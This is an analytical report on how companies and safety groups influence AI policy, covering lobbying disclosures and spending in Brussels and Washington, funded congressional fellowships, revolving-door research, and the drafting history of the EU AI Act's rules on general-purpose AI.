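The European Commission consulted the public in 2020, a year before it proposed the AI Act. It asked people to rate concerns about AI and possible legal requirements from 1 (not important at all) to 5 (very important). *AI Regulation in the European Union* (Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith, 2023) analysed 505 of the 1,216 responses, leaving out private citizens, anonymous replies and organisations from outside the EU.

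Every type of organisation supported mandatory rules on matters such as human oversight, record-keeping and accuracy. Businesses rated these rules 4.18 on average, compared with 4.54 for academic institutions and 4.72 for non-governmental organisations. Businesses were also less concerned about AI's dangers (3.92, compared with 4.39 and 4.60). The gaps between businesses and other organisations were wider in countries with a stronger commercial AI sector. Technology companies and other businesses wanted about equally strict rules.

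A high rating in a questionnaire doesn't commit a company to anything, so it is weak evidence of what the company will accept later. In June 2023, when the Parliament adopted its position on the Act, about 150 business executives signed an open letter calling for laxer rules. The ratings are also incomplete, because none of the six questions about concerns dealt specifically with general-purpose models, which became central to the debate about severe risks. An organisation worried about these models could say so only in the open answers, which Tallberg and colleagues did not score.

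Anyone could respond online, but an especially large number of respondents were groups based in Belgium, probably because many organisations keep a lobbying office in Brussels. Leaving these groups out did not change the results, so the gap between businesses and others does not depend on lobbyists who live near the institutions. But Tallberg and colleagues studied what organisations wanted, not whether the Commission gave it to them.

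Other researchers have used software to sort much larger numbers of responses. Bertaglia, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *Traceable by Design*, processed 4,322 submissions on the EU's planned Digital Fairness Act, which covers practices such as addictive design. Their system attaches an exact quotation to every topic it records, so an analyst can check the original. It also found concerns that the Commission had not listed, such as age verification. *Traceable by Design* mentions an earlier project that grouped 830 responses on the AI Act and two other digital laws by topic. Such tools can show who made which demands, but someone still has to compare those demands with the law.

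### Why matching words do not prove influence

Nobody appears to have published a systematic comparison of lobby groups' position papers with the amendments to the AI Act. The closest work is *Studying Lobby Influence in the European Parliament* (2023), which matches position papers with members' speeches and amendments on many subjects. It first looks for passages with similar meanings, then tests whether one supports or contradicts the other. The second step is needed because opponents often use the same vocabulary. In one pair, a member's speech defended the Privacy Shield, an arrangement for sending personal data to the United States, while a very similar passage in a position paper opposed it.

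The researchers checked the links indirectly, against tweets and records of meetings, and found that the links mostly followed ideological lines. This pattern makes the links plausible, but it would also appear if members and lobby groups simply shared the same views.

Even when a law uses the same wording as a comment, the comment may not have influenced it. For example, a charity in London might ask the Commission to make AI developers report serious incidents within 72 hours, and the final law might contain that deadline. The official who wrote it may have taken it from the EU's data protection law, which already gives organisations 72 hours to report a data breach, or the charity may have copied it from a leaked draft. The charity could also influence the law without any of its wording appearing there, for example by persuading the official to delete a loophole.

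Another problem is that rules change a great deal whether or not a particular group comments. Leahey measured this in the United States in *Only One-Third of Proposed Regulatory Obligations Survive to the Final Rule*. At that rate, a group that objected to nine obligations could expect about six of them to change or disappear even if nobody at the agency read its comment. If the group then reports that six of its nine objections succeeded, that is very little evidence that its comment influenced the rule.

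Researchers can measure a comment's influence better by using the agency's own explanation for changing a rule. *How Corporate Lobbying Can Undermine Governance Rulemaking* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025) describes a study of 25 corporate governance rules from the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The study identified the letters that the agency cited in footnotes about material changes, and checked whether each change went in the direction the commenter had requested. This test is stricter than counting citations or shared words, but the agency may already have planned the change.

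Coincidence is also less likely if a distinctive phrase first appears in one group's submission, is missing from the draft officials had at the time, and appears in the next draft. Researchers can check for this by comparing dated drafts where officials took feedback on a published draft, as they did for the EU's Code of Practice and California's frontier AI report. They would still need to ask whether someone made the same request in a private meeting.

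### When comments are not enough

Agencies sometimes make rules without asking for comments first. A 2012 report by the US Government Accountability Office, cited in *Open Minds and Harmless Errors* (Hickman and Thomson, 2016), found that agencies issued 35% of major federal rules and 44% of other rules without prior notice and comment. Agencies did take comments afterwards on most of these major rules, and they often made changes in response. The practice has continued. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2025), which campaigns for the use of science in policy, analysed actions at six US agencies in the first months of President Trump's second term, including final rules issued without notice.

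The comment period also ends before the White House reviews the final draft. Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, studied more than 1,500 rules that went through White House review. They used plagiarism software to measure how much the text changed between the draft the agency submitted and the rule it issued. Rules that drew more lobbying during the review changed more. Rules were more likely to change when only businesses lobbied, but not when only public interest groups did. In The Regulatory Review's *OIRA’s Impact on Rulemaking* (2020), Haeder and Yackee note that public interest groups lobbied unopposed in only a handful of cases, so the data could easily have missed an effect.

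At this stage, someone who follows the rule closely could add to the effect of a written comment. The study compared rules by who lobbied, not by where the lobbyists lived. A group in another city can also request a review meeting, but it would have to notice that the draft had reached the White House and make its request before the review ended.

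## Lobbying records on AI policy in Brussels and Washington

Agencies publish most written comments, but private contact with officials appears in public records only where someone has to report it. Brussels keeps better records of lobbying meetings than Washington does, but worse records of lobbying money.

### What lobbyists have to disclose

Organisations that lobby the EU institutions enter their staff, finances and interests in the EU Transparency Register, which had 17,269 entries in April 2026. Companies and trade associations report their yearly lobbying budget in bands, such as €500,000 to €599,999. Since September 2021, organisations that consider themselves non-commercial have instead reported their total budget and main funders. A safety charity that spent €3 million a year, including €100,000 on contact with officials, would therefore be listed at €3 million, while a company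 that did the same amount of lobbying would be listed at €100,000.

The amounts are also unreliable, because registration is voluntary and nobody can fine an organisation for a wrong entry. *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026), by the German campaign group LobbyControl and Corporate Europe Observatory, gives the example of the European Biogas Association, which declared a budget of under €100,000 but also twelve full-time lobbyists and payments of €156,000 to consultancies. The two groups worry most about companies that declare too little, but after they complained about suspicious entries in 2025, about 95% of the €47.7 million in corrections came from entries that were too high or should not have been there.

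The European Commission must now publish more of its lobby meetings than it used to, which may explain why Transparency International EU counted 27,523 between December 2024 and April 2026, more than in the whole of the previous five-year term. The logs still leave out spontaneous conversations, which don't count as meetings.

In the United States, a lobbying firm must register for each client from which it receives or expects more than $3,500 in a quarter, according to GAO's *2025 Lobbying Disclosure*, a review by Congress's audit office. It then reports every quarter, as do companies with their own registered lobbyists. The reports list the money involved, the bills and topics, and the chambers or agencies that the lobbyists contacted, but not the officials' names or the number of meetings. Anyone can see that OpenAI contacted the Commerce Department in the summer of 2026, but not whether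 its lobbyists spoke to the secretary or to a junior analyst. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) points out that the reports also don't show which side a company took on a topic.

People who spend less than a fifth of their working time lobbying for a client generally don't have to register, so the federal filings leave out many think-tank researchers who brief officials. They also leave out most campaigning aimed at voters, including the almost $200 million that major AI players are putting into super PACs (groups that can spend unlimited sums on elections), according to Fortune (2026).

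### Counts in Washington

*Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026), a report for the consumer group Public Citizen, counts the lobbyists whose US federal lobbying filings mentioned AI, autonomous vehicles or data centres at least once in a year. There were 3,570 in 2025, or 26% of all federal lobbyists, up from 1,332, or 11%, in 2022.

The count includes any lobbyist who mentioned AI at least once in a year, so a hospital association's lobbyist who raised it once counts the same as someone who works on nothing else. The search also misses some lobbyists, such as those who wrote "energy infrastructure" when they meant data centres.

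Many lobbyists have several clients. Counting each pairing of a lobbyist with a client separately raises the total to 6,110 in 2025, compared with 1,672 in 2022. Companies and their trade associations account for 5,016 of the 2025 pairings, or 82%. The other 18% belong to unions, universities and advocacy groups of every kind, so groups that work on severe AI risks probably account for a much smaller share.

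The new report gives 2,210 AI lobbyists for 2023 and 3,570 for 2025, a rise of 62%. An earlier Public Citizen report, which Common Dreams covered, gave more than 3,400 for 2023, so comparing that figure with the 2025 one would wrongly suggest that growth had nearly stopped. The older figure probably counted pairings, since those more than doubled between 2022 and 2023.

Spending on AI lobbying alone is harder to estimate. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* puts Washington lobbyists' income from AI work at almost $130 million in 2025, including a record $37.2 million in the fourth quarter. *K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech* (Oprysko, 2026) reports more than $53 million for the first quarter of 2026, up 36% from a year earlier. That implies about $39 million for the first quarter of 2025, which is more than Bloomberg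 Government's record for the fourth quarter, so the two figures must measure different things, though both sources show rapid growth.

The AI developers started lobbying late. Anthropic first registered in 2023 and spent at least $50,000 in the third quarter of that year, according to Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023). In the third quarter of 2026, it spent $2.11 million, OpenAI spent $1.53 million and the chip designer Nvidia spent $2.15 million. Each amount was the most that company had spent on lobbying in a quarter.

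The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a US watchdog, put the three companies' combined spending in that quarter at $7.5 million, 61% more than a year earlier. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) notes that the individual filings add up to $5.79 million. It attributes the difference to accounting, because Nvidia uses a definition of lobbying from tax law and the other two use the one in the lobbying law. That makes the companies hard to compare, but it can't explain why POGO's total is higher than the sum of their filings. POGO probably added something else, perhaps the fees that outside lobbying firms report separately.

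### Counts in Brussels

In October 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl put the technology industry's declared spending on EU lobbying at €151 million a year (Kroet, 2025, *Big Tech spending on Brussels lobbying hits record high, report claims*). Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech lobby power in Brussels continues to grow* (2023) gave €97 million for 2021 and €113 million for 2023. The €73 million in LobbyControl's 2026 report covers only the industry's 23 largest spenders, so it doesn't mean that total spending has since halved.

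These totals don't separate AI from other subjects, because each organisation declares one budget for all of them. But AI was the most lobbied topic in the first half of 2025, according to the two groups' analysis in MLex's *Tech lobby's expenditure in EU hit record high* (2025). Digital Watch's *Big Tech ramps up Brussels lobbying as EU considers easing digital rules* reports from the same study that the industry had the equivalent of 890 full-time lobbyists, 437 of them with passes to the Parliament, which has 720 members. Marinescu's *Big Tech has allocated 151 million euros to undermine EU legislation* (2025) reports that large technology companies had 146 meetings with the Commission and 232 with members of the Parliament in those six months, or about three every working day.

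Transparency International EU found that 500 organisations, about 3% of those on the register, had 47% of the Commission meetings. Of the 100 organisations with the most access, 84 represented corporate interests. Non-governmental organisations made up 27% of the register but took part in only 16% of the meetings. The Commission may be turning them down, or they may ask for fewer meetings because they have fewer staff. The logs leave out refused requests, so they can't be used to distinguish between these explanations.

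Invitations are more direct evidence of whom officials want to hear from. Before it proposed the Digital Omnibus, a 2025 package of changes to EU digital laws including the AI Act, the Commission held five workshops to test how the existing rules worked in practice. LobbyControl counted 138 participants, 114 of them companies and nine civil society organisations. Some tilt towards companies is unsurprising because the workshops were about the burden of compliance, but nine places for civil society left little room for anyone who worked on severe risks.

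### Companies and safety groups compared

Groups that lobby on severe AI risks include the Future of Life Institute, Americans for Responsible Innovation, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Encode. Truthout reports that groups working on AI governance and civil rights typically spend in the low six figures a year on federal lobbying. Those groups have different aims, so the range is only a rough guide to what any one safety group spends.

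In the table, the US amounts for companies come from Infobae, Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* and *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (both 2026), and UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026). The numbers of lobbyists come from Tanglis and O'Grady, the EU budgets from LobbyControl, and the meetings from AppleInsider. A dash marks a figure that these sources don't give.

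| Organisation | US federal lobbying, one quarter of 2026 | US lobbyists reporting AI work, 2025 | Declared EU lobbying budget, yearly | Commission meetings, January–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $5.99m (Q2) | 55 | €10m or more | – |
| Amazon | $4.4m (Q1) | 48 | €9m | 43 |
| Google | $3.57m (Q2) | 45 | – | – |
| Apple | $3.1m (Q3) | – | €8m | 29 |
| Microsoft | $2.69m (Q2) | 63 | €7m | – |
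| Nvidia | $2.15m (Q3) | 28 | – | – |
| Anthropic | $2.11m (Q3) | – | – | – |
| OpenAI | $1.53m (Q3) | – | – | – |
| Typical AI governance or civil rights group | Low six figures a year | – | Whole budget only | – |

If "low six figures" means $200,000 a year, such a group spends about $50,000 a quarter, roughly what Anthropic reported in its first year of lobbying. Anthropic now spends about 42 times as much.

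The comparison is imprecise because company totals include lobbying on tax, privacy and child safety, while safety groups do much of their work through research and briefings that may not count as lobbying. Company totals also depend on which corporate entities are included. Google's total for the second quarter was $3.57 million, while Issue One, a US group that campaigns for political reform, counted $5.3 million for its parent company, Alphabet.

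### Companies that want stricter rules

Companies that lobby on AI policy have some large disputes with each other. Both Anthropic and Nvidia reported lobbying on export controls in the third quarter of 2026, but Anthropic has publicly argued for tighter limits on sales of advanced chips to China, while Nvidia wants to sell more chips there. POGO's total adds their spending together, so it counts two opponents as one lobby. Fortune reports that Anthropic and OpenAI also backed opposing AI bills in Illinois in the spring of 2026. Infobae reports that Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI Action, says all the money is on the side of no regulation, which overlooks these disputes.

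A safety group can gain a wealthy ally this way, but only on issues where their interests match. Export controls place little burden on Anthropic and may hold back its Chinese competitors, so an official could reasonably discount its support for them. The official would have more reason to trust Anthropic's support for a rule that also burdened the company, such as a requirement to let outsiders test its models before release.

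### How companies influence policy outside the records

Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), a study of industry influence in the United States. Fifteen described agenda-setting, in which companies shape which problems and solutions policymakers discuss. Thirteen mentioned advocacy, ten mentioned influence over academics, and nine mentioned control over information. Seven mentioned companies' status among officials, and seven mentioned their influence on the media.

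These numbers show how many experts thought of each channel, not how much difference it made. Of the six channels, only advocacy would normally appear in lobbying records, and those records omit what companies ask for. Henshall (2024) reported in *TIME* that companies that sounded open to regulation in public tended to argue for permissive or voluntary rules in closed meetings.

One example of agenda-setting is the open letter that Meta coordinated in September 2024 under the name "EU needs AI". The letter was presented as representing European businesses, but LobbyControl found that at least a third of its supporters worked for Meta, received money from it or had a close partnership with it. The letter appeared less than two weeks after Mario Draghi singled out the AI Act for deregulation in his report on European competitiveness. Meta was therefore adding to existing pressure, which makes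 it hard to say how much the letter contributed to the changes that the Commission proposed a year later.

### What the imbalance means for safety groups

Academics quoted by Moore (2026) in *AI Boom on K Street* think that lobbyists who "educate" congressional offices about AI have an advantage over public-interest groups. This gives some support to the argument for placing safety staff near governments as a counterweight to companies. If the academics are right, a safety specialist would be most useful in an office that has so far learned about AI only from the companies that sell it. Wei and colleagues' experts also recommended more technical expertise in government and civil society, and better access for civil society groups.

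Sceptics can reply that a group with two lobbyists won't change much when Microsoft alone has 63 who work at least partly on AI. Companies can give many more briefings than the group can, and keep doing so for years. On this view, a charity should spend its money where companies' spending has less influence, for example on research that journalists and courts will use.

Money alone doesn't decide results in Congress. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large AI companies, told the *Financial Times* that the industry had resoundingly lost its fight to get Congress to block state AI laws. But she thought the industry had had a good quarter overall because so little regulation had changed, and she attributed the government's preference for light measures over enforceable rules to the industry's lobbying. Her comments appear in Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*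 (2026), a Greek newspaper's July 2026 account of the *Financial Times* article.

The industry lost when it needed Congress to pass a bill but did well when it needed Congress to do nothing, which fits Lerner's view that lobbying money is more effective at opposing a proposal than at supporting one. But Congress often fails to pass bills for reasons unrelated to lobbying, so safety groups can't take much credit for the industry's defeat.

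A charity also cannot infer from companies' spending that lobbying works. Nvidia spent $6 million on lobbying in 2025 and had a market value of about $6 trillion in the autumn of 2026. A policy change that raised its value by one part in a million would cover the cost, so Nvidia could sensibly pay for lobbying that almost never succeeded. A charity with $200,000 has to give up something important to pay for lobbying with such low odds.

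A funder needs to know how much one more safety specialist would change, and the ratio of company lobbyists to safety lobbyists doesn't show this. The Commission's meeting logs could help. A researcher could pick AI rules on which companies had similar numbers of meetings, and check whether the drafts changed differently where a safety group had also met the officials in charge. Safety groups probably choose the rules where they expect to succeed, so the comparison would tend to overstate their effect. The US filings can't be used for this comparison because they don't show which officials lobbyists met.

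## People who move between advocacy and government

Lobbying records don't cover the people who write the laws, even though some of them used to be advocates and others are paid by an outside organisation. A government job puts an advocate closest to lawmaking, because someone on a legislator's staff can see a draft before any lobbyist does. But an organisation that helps someone get the job can't decide what they do there.

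### Fellowships in Washington

In a fellowship, an outside organisation pays a specialist to work in a government office for a fixed period. TechCongress, a US non-profit, has placed technologists in Congress since 2015. Its founder, former congressional staffer Travis Moore, told the Roll Call column *Trading startups for statutes* (2026) that he had found himself "increasingly underwater" as technology issues came up. The Horizon Institute for Public Service has run a similar programme since 2022, mainly for specialists in AI and biotechnology.

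The table draws on *11 Years of TechCongress Recruitment & Selections* (Khan), *the Senior Congressional innovation Fellowship* (TechCongress), *Senior Program Associate* (Horizon Institute for Public Service, a job advert from early 2026), *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (Binghamton University, 2026) and *Horizon Fellowship* (Grantable).

| | TechCongress | Horizon |
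|---|---|---|
| Where fellows work | Congress | Congress, federal agencies, think tanks |
| Length | One year | Up to two years |
| Fellows placed | Nearly 140 by June 2026 | More than 80 before the 2026 cohort |
| 2026 cohort | 15 | 35 |
| Yearly pay | $96,750 for senior fellows | $113,000, or $75,000 for junior fellows |

Horizon's total includes fellows at think tanks, who work outside the government, so fewer than 80 had a chance to write official texts. Horizon also pays $15,000 towards health care. With that included, one fellow costs a donor about as much as a typical AI governance or civil rights group spends on federal lobbying in a year.

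TechCongress chooses its fellows and then sends their details to congressional offices. According to TechCongress' *How to host a fellow*, the offices interview whomever they like and make offers, which fellows may decline. TechCongress pays the fellow a stipend, and ethics rules bar the office from adding to it. An office normally can't host fellows two years in a row, because fellows are not supposed to replace permanent staff.

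Fellows do much the same work as those staff. TechCongress lists writing legislation and preparing hearings among their duties. POGO's *Insidious and Totally Legal Way That Industry Has Infiltrated Congress* adds that they write speeches and represent the member in meetings. Outsiders may also send a senator draft legislation, but Senate rules forbid senators to direct an outside organisation to do Senate work. A senator's chief of staff can therefore tell a fellow to rewrite a clause by the next morning, but a charity would have to offer to do it.

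Few of these fellows work specifically on severe AI risks. TechCongress' *Where They're Serving* describes the work of the 15 fellows in the 2026 cohort. Nine cover AI, mostly alongside subjects such as energy, national security or the future of work. None of the descriptions mentions severe risks, although the fellow with Senator Brian Schatz works on AI governance and may well deal with them.

### What the ethics rules require

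The Senate Ethics Committee's *Prohibition of Unofficial Office Accounts* requires that a fellowship primarily educate the fellow rather than get the office's work done. The duties that TechCongress advertises are hard to reconcile with that rule. A fellow funded primarily by a single company, individual or industry may not work on issues related to that funder's interests. If someone other than the government pays a fellow for more than four weeks of work, the supervising senator must publicly report the source and the amount.

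The House has a similar conflict-of-interest rule. Its Ethics Committee tells members not to give fellows duties that would directly or indirectly benefit their sponsors. But fellows the House doesn't pay are not House employees, and the committee only recommends that offices hold them to all the House rules.

Compliance used to be poor. *Congress (Still) Fails to Enforce Ethics Rules for Fellows*, by the watchdog POGO, compared the Senate's files with public lists of fellows. The American Association for the Advancement of Science listed 230 Senate placements between 2008 and 2018, but only 30% of those fellows had submitted both required forms. About 14% of the reports that Senate fellows filed from April 2016 to July 2018 left out who was paying them. The House required no such reports.

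POGO also describes a fellow who received $60,000 from the American Nuclear Society in the year he worked on a Senate energy bill. The society had lobbied for nuclear provisions that senators later added to the bill. POGO doesn't claim that the society used him to manipulate the text, and the bill never became law. Even in a case this suspicious, the public record shows that the fellow had access, but not which sections he worked on or whether he changed anything.

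### Secondments and hiring in Brussels

The European Commission also borrows outside staff, but mostly from governments. These seconded national experts remain employed at home, usually by a ministry or another public body. Their employer keeps paying their salary and the Commission adds an allowance, generally for up to four years. A charity can't normally place its own employee this way, though a specialist from a national AI safety institute might qualify. The nearest European counterpart to Horizon is the Talos Fellowship, which trains people for careers in AI policy and places many of them at think tanks, so they start outside the EU institutions.

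The Commission's AI Office mostly hires its technical staff directly. The Commission advertised for technology specialists in early 2024 and said the office would eventually have more than 140 staff. By 2025 it had over 125, but that includes lawyers, economists and administrators, so it doesn't show how many could test an advanced model. The specialists' contracts are temporary, and applicants generally need to be EU citizens, which rules out most researchers from London or Berkeley.

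Low pay is harder to fix at the EU's AI Office than in Washington. In Congress, a donor can narrow the gap with private-sector salaries by paying for a fellow. EU staff need permission to accept outside payments for their work, so a donor can't simply top up their salaries. A safety charity anywhere can still tell good candidates about the jobs and help them prepare. Those who are hired will help decide whether developers' safety measures are adequate, which may matter more than another amendment to the AI Act.

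### What fellows do next

Fellowship programmes often point to their alumni's careers. By December 2025, TechCongress had placed 130 fellows, and 35 of them (27%) had then taken full-time jobs in Congress. TechCongress' *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025) describes five who did so that year, including one who became an adviser to Senator Cynthia Lummis on AI and export controls. Other fellows left Congress. In New America's *Bringing Tech Talent to the Halls of Congress*, Moore mentions one who became policy director of the Pentagon's AI centre and others who went to Microsoft and Google.

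Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a recommendation to donors, reports that every fellow who had completed Horizon's programme stayed in policy or public service. But people who apply for such a fellowship usually want that kind of career already. To find out what the fellowship added, a researcher would need to compare fellows with applicants who narrowly missed a place.

Even a large effect on careers wouldn't show that fellows change laws. Showing that would require comparing offices that had a fellow with similar offices that didn't, and none of these figures comes from such a comparison. A comparison with offices in general would be misleading, because an office that asks for an AI specialist probably already plans to work on AI.

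TechCongress's rules would allow a better test. Because fellows can turn down offers, a researcher could compare offices that got a fellow with offices that wanted one but were turned down. The researcher could also check whether an office introduces fewer AI bills in the year when it can't have a TechCongress fellow. However, fellows may decline the offices where they expect to achieve least, and either comparison would require pooling many cohorts because there are only about 15 fellows a year. For now, the trial that matched outside researchers with congressional offices is better evidence that technical help can change a bill, although those researchers didn't join the staff.

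### What a connection is worth

People who leave government jobs keep their contacts, and US lobbying records show roughly what clients will pay for those contacts. In *Revolving Door Lobbyists*, Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2012) studied how the revenue of lobbyists who had been congressional staff changed when the politician they used to work for left Congress.

When a US senator left office, the revenue of lobbyists who had worked for that senator fell by 24% compared with that of lobbyists whose former employers belonged to the same party and chamber but stayed in office. For a typical former staffer, this was a drop of about $182,000 a year in the total value of the contracts they worked on, often with colleagues. Their revenue had not been falling before the senator left, and it was still about 20% lower three years later.

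A lobbyist knew as much about policy the day after the senator left as the day before, so clients must have been paying partly for the connection. The results by committee support this. Lobbyists lost 36% of their revenue if the departing senator sat on the Finance Committee and 31% if the senator sat on Appropriations. Blanes i Vidal and colleagues found no clear loss when the senator sat on neither. The sample was small, with only 88 lobbyists affected by a senator's departure.

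Egerod and McCrain (2023), in *Lobbyists into Government*, identified 815 lobbyists who took government jobs between 2001 and 2020, three-quarters of them as congressional staff. A lobbying firm's revenue rose by about 36%, or $320,000 a year, when one of its lobbyists entered government. The firms earned more from the clients they had and didn't gain new ones. The main estimate uses only 142 of these moves, and for the first six months its 95% interval runs from about 11% to 78%. After a year, the estimated gain was smaller and no longer clearly different from zero.

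Both studies measure what clients pay for access, not whether that access changes the law. A drug company might pay its lobbying firm an extra $10,000 because one of the firm's former lobbyists now works for a Senate committee. The company might get a clause changed, or it might learn two weeks early that the clause will stay, which helps it prepare. It might also get nothing and never find out, since it can't see what the committee would have done otherwise. The firm's revenue would rise by the same $10,000 in each case. Blanes i Vidal and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct evidence that clients get a return on their money.

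The two teams also disagree about what clients are buying. Blanes i Vidal and colleagues think their results fit poorly with the theory of legislative subsidy, which holds that a lobbyist's value comes mainly from expertise. Egerod and McCrain think a connection makes it easier to provide that expertise, because the official already trusts the lobbyist. If they are right, a safety group could benefit when one of its researchers joins a Senate office, but the benefit would probably depend on both the researcher and the senator staying in their jobs.

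Of the 815 lobbyists who went into government, 35% had returned to lobbying by the end of the study, more than half of them to their old firm. An AI safety specialist in government who expects to return to a charity also has a reason to stay on good terms with it, even if nobody there asks her for a favour.

### The dispute over funded AI fellows

In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker since renamed Coefficient Giving, was funding more than a dozen AI fellows in Washington. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) summarised the findings for *Fortune*. Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who were leading the Senate's work on AI legislation with the majority leader, each had one of these fellows. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was planning a licensing system for AI, had one who came directly from OpenAI.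 Others worked for congressional committees and for the departments of defence, state and homeland security.

The critics feared that the fellows would turn Congress's attention to long-term risks and away from rules that would constrain companies sooner. They also objected to the funder's ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. These concerns are harder to reconcile in Blumenthal's case, because a licensing system would constrain AI companies. But it could still help the largest of them if smaller rivals couldn't afford a licence.

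The reporting showed that the fellows had access to important offices. It is weaker evidence of influence, because senators who were already writing AI laws had good reason to want an AI specialist and might have written similar laws without one.

Lazzaro says the arrangement was legal under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970. That law mainly covers loans of staff to federal agencies, so the ethics rules matter more for fellows in Congress. It isn't obvious how the Senate's conflict rule applies to a foundation, which has no product to sell but may care a great deal about AI policy. If caring about a policy counts as an "interest", a fellow funded mainly by a foundation that supports AI safety work could hardly work on AI at all. If only a financial interest counts, the rule would hardly limit that fellow, but it would still apply to one paid by an AI developer.

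Fellowship bodies can limit a donor's influence over a fellow. In a recruitment notice, TechCongress states that no funder provides more than 20% of its budget, that funders have no say in who becomes a fellow or where they work, and that it serves both parties equally. These rules make it hard for a donor to give a fellow instructions, but donors can still affect which specialists Congress has to choose from by paying for more AI fellows. Supporters can answer that congressional offices still choose their own fellows, and that without donor-funded staff the offices would depend more on what companies tell them.

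One commenter in the effective altruism movement raised a different concern in the forum thread *Politico article on Open Phil Horizon Fellowship and EA*, citing the claim that many of the movement's institutions avoid funding public campaigns for a pause in AI development because it could cost them influence. If so, placing people in government may make donors less willing to support outside pressure, even where that would work better.

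The Senate's conflict rule has changed little since POGO described it in 2018. The current guidance, which includes a pay threshold for 2025, still bars fellows from work related to the interests of the "individual, company, or industry" that funds them. POGO also found that fellowship bodies did not have to disclose their own funders, so a form could have named Horizon as a fellow's source of pay without mentioning Open Philanthropy.

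Congress could avoid much of the problem by paying for more fellows itself. In *Written Testimony before the Select Committee on the Modernization of Congress* (2021), TechCongress's founder asked Congress to expand the two fellowship programmes it already funded, one for technology and national security. Publicly funded fellows would have no obligation to a donor, but Congress would decide how many worked on AI, and it might choose fewer than safety donors would pay for.

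## The EU case, from the 2021 draft AI Act to its enforcement

To find out whether an advocate changed a particular clause, a researcher can follow the clause through its drafts and check what each group had asked for before each change. This method, called process tracing, can show influence that figures on meetings, spending and careers can't. It suits the EU's AI Act because the duties on general-purpose AI (GPAI) changed several times between 2021 and 2023, and many of the drafts and lobbying papers are now public.

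The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a US non-profit working on risks that could destroy humanity, opened a Brussels office in mid-2021, soon after the Commission proposed the Act. NEWS.am, summarising a late-2022 Politico report, says that FLI's team of three had influenced some of the Act's most controversial elements and that Google and Microsoft had been on the losing side. Kai Zenner, an adviser to the centre-right member of the European Parliament Axel Voss, called the team pragmatic and praised its legal and technical expertise. If the report is right, FLI is a good example of advocates changing an AI law by working near government.

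### Seven versions of the GPAI duties

The table draws mainly on *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) and *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine* (Schyns, 2023), a report for the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory. "Foundation model" was the Parliament's term for a model that is trained on broad data and that others can adapt to many tasks.

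| Date | Text | Duties on GPAI providers |
|---|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | Commission proposal | None |
| November 2021 | First Council compromise | None: selling GPAI did not by itself bring a provider under the law |
| May 2022 | French presidency's draft | Checks by the provider itself, less strict than for high-risk systems |
| 6 December 2022 | Council position | Some high-risk duties, but only after the Commission had adapted them in a later act |
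| 14 June 2023 | Parliament position | New Article 28b: foundation model providers must deal with foreseeable risks |
| November 2023 | French, German and Italian proposal | Codes of conduct and factsheets called model cards, in place of rules for foundation models |
| 8 December 2023 | Political deal | Basic duties for GPAI models, stricter ones for models with systemic risk |

### Before ChatGPT

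The Commission wanted to regulate how people used AI, not the models themselves. Council minutes quoted by Schyns show that the Commission saw no need to define general-purpose AI, "as only high-risk use is regulated". A bank that used a language model to assess loan applicants would have had to comply, but the company that built the model would not have.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) published a position paper on the proposed AI Act in August 2021, according to its *Strengthening the European Union AI Act*. Three months later, the Council's first compromise text was the first to mention general-purpose AI. The timing is consistent with FLI having influenced the text, but the text mostly protected providers, the opposite of what FLI later asked for.

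France, which held the Council presidency in the first half of 2022, then proposed duties for GPAI providers. Some governments welcomed the idea, while others said the law should not cover GPAI at all. Companies and their allies lobbied against it:

- Google told the Commission in July 2022 that GPAI providers would find several of the Act's requirements "difficult or impossible to meet in practice".
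- Microsoft wrote to the Czech presidency that autumn that the Act needed no section on GPAI.
- BSA, a software trade association that Microsoft helped to create, organised a letter in September urging the EU to reject the GPAI proposals.
- The US government sent the Czech presidency an informal paper that month with similar objections.

Shortly before releasing ChatGPT, OpenAI also argued that the law should focus on uses of AI. On the other side, FLI published a letter on 25 October 2022 in which ten civil society organisations, including the digital rights groups EDRi and Access Now, asked for duties on GPAI providers. Open Future's *Future of Life Institute open letter for the inclusion of GPAI* (2022) summarises the argument that a few very well-resourced companies build these systems and should share responsibility with the businesses that use them.

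The Council's position of December 2022 gave each side something. It covered GPAI, as FLI wanted, but left the Commission to work out the duties at least a year and a half later. Providers could also avoid these duties by ruling out high-risk uses of their systems. According to NEWS.am's summary, Politico presented Google and Microsoft as losers in these debates, whereas Schyns, writing for Corporate Europe Observatory, calls the delay a win for large technology companies. Both organisations had reasons for their emphasis, since Politico was profiling FLI and Corporate Europe Observatory campaigns against corporate lobbying.

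If FLI influenced the text, it doesn't seem to have relied on many meetings. By mid-January 2023, members of the Parliament had recorded 1,012 lobby meetings on AI, including 28 with Google and 14 with Microsoft. FLI was not in the top ten, so it had at most nine recorded meetings. But only some members had to record their meetings, and their assistants and the Council's diplomats did not have to.

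### The Parliament after ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, while the Parliament was still writing its position. By March 2023, the two members leading the work, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, had proposed treating AI that writes complex texts without human oversight as high-risk. Voss objected that this would cover many activities that were not risky at all.

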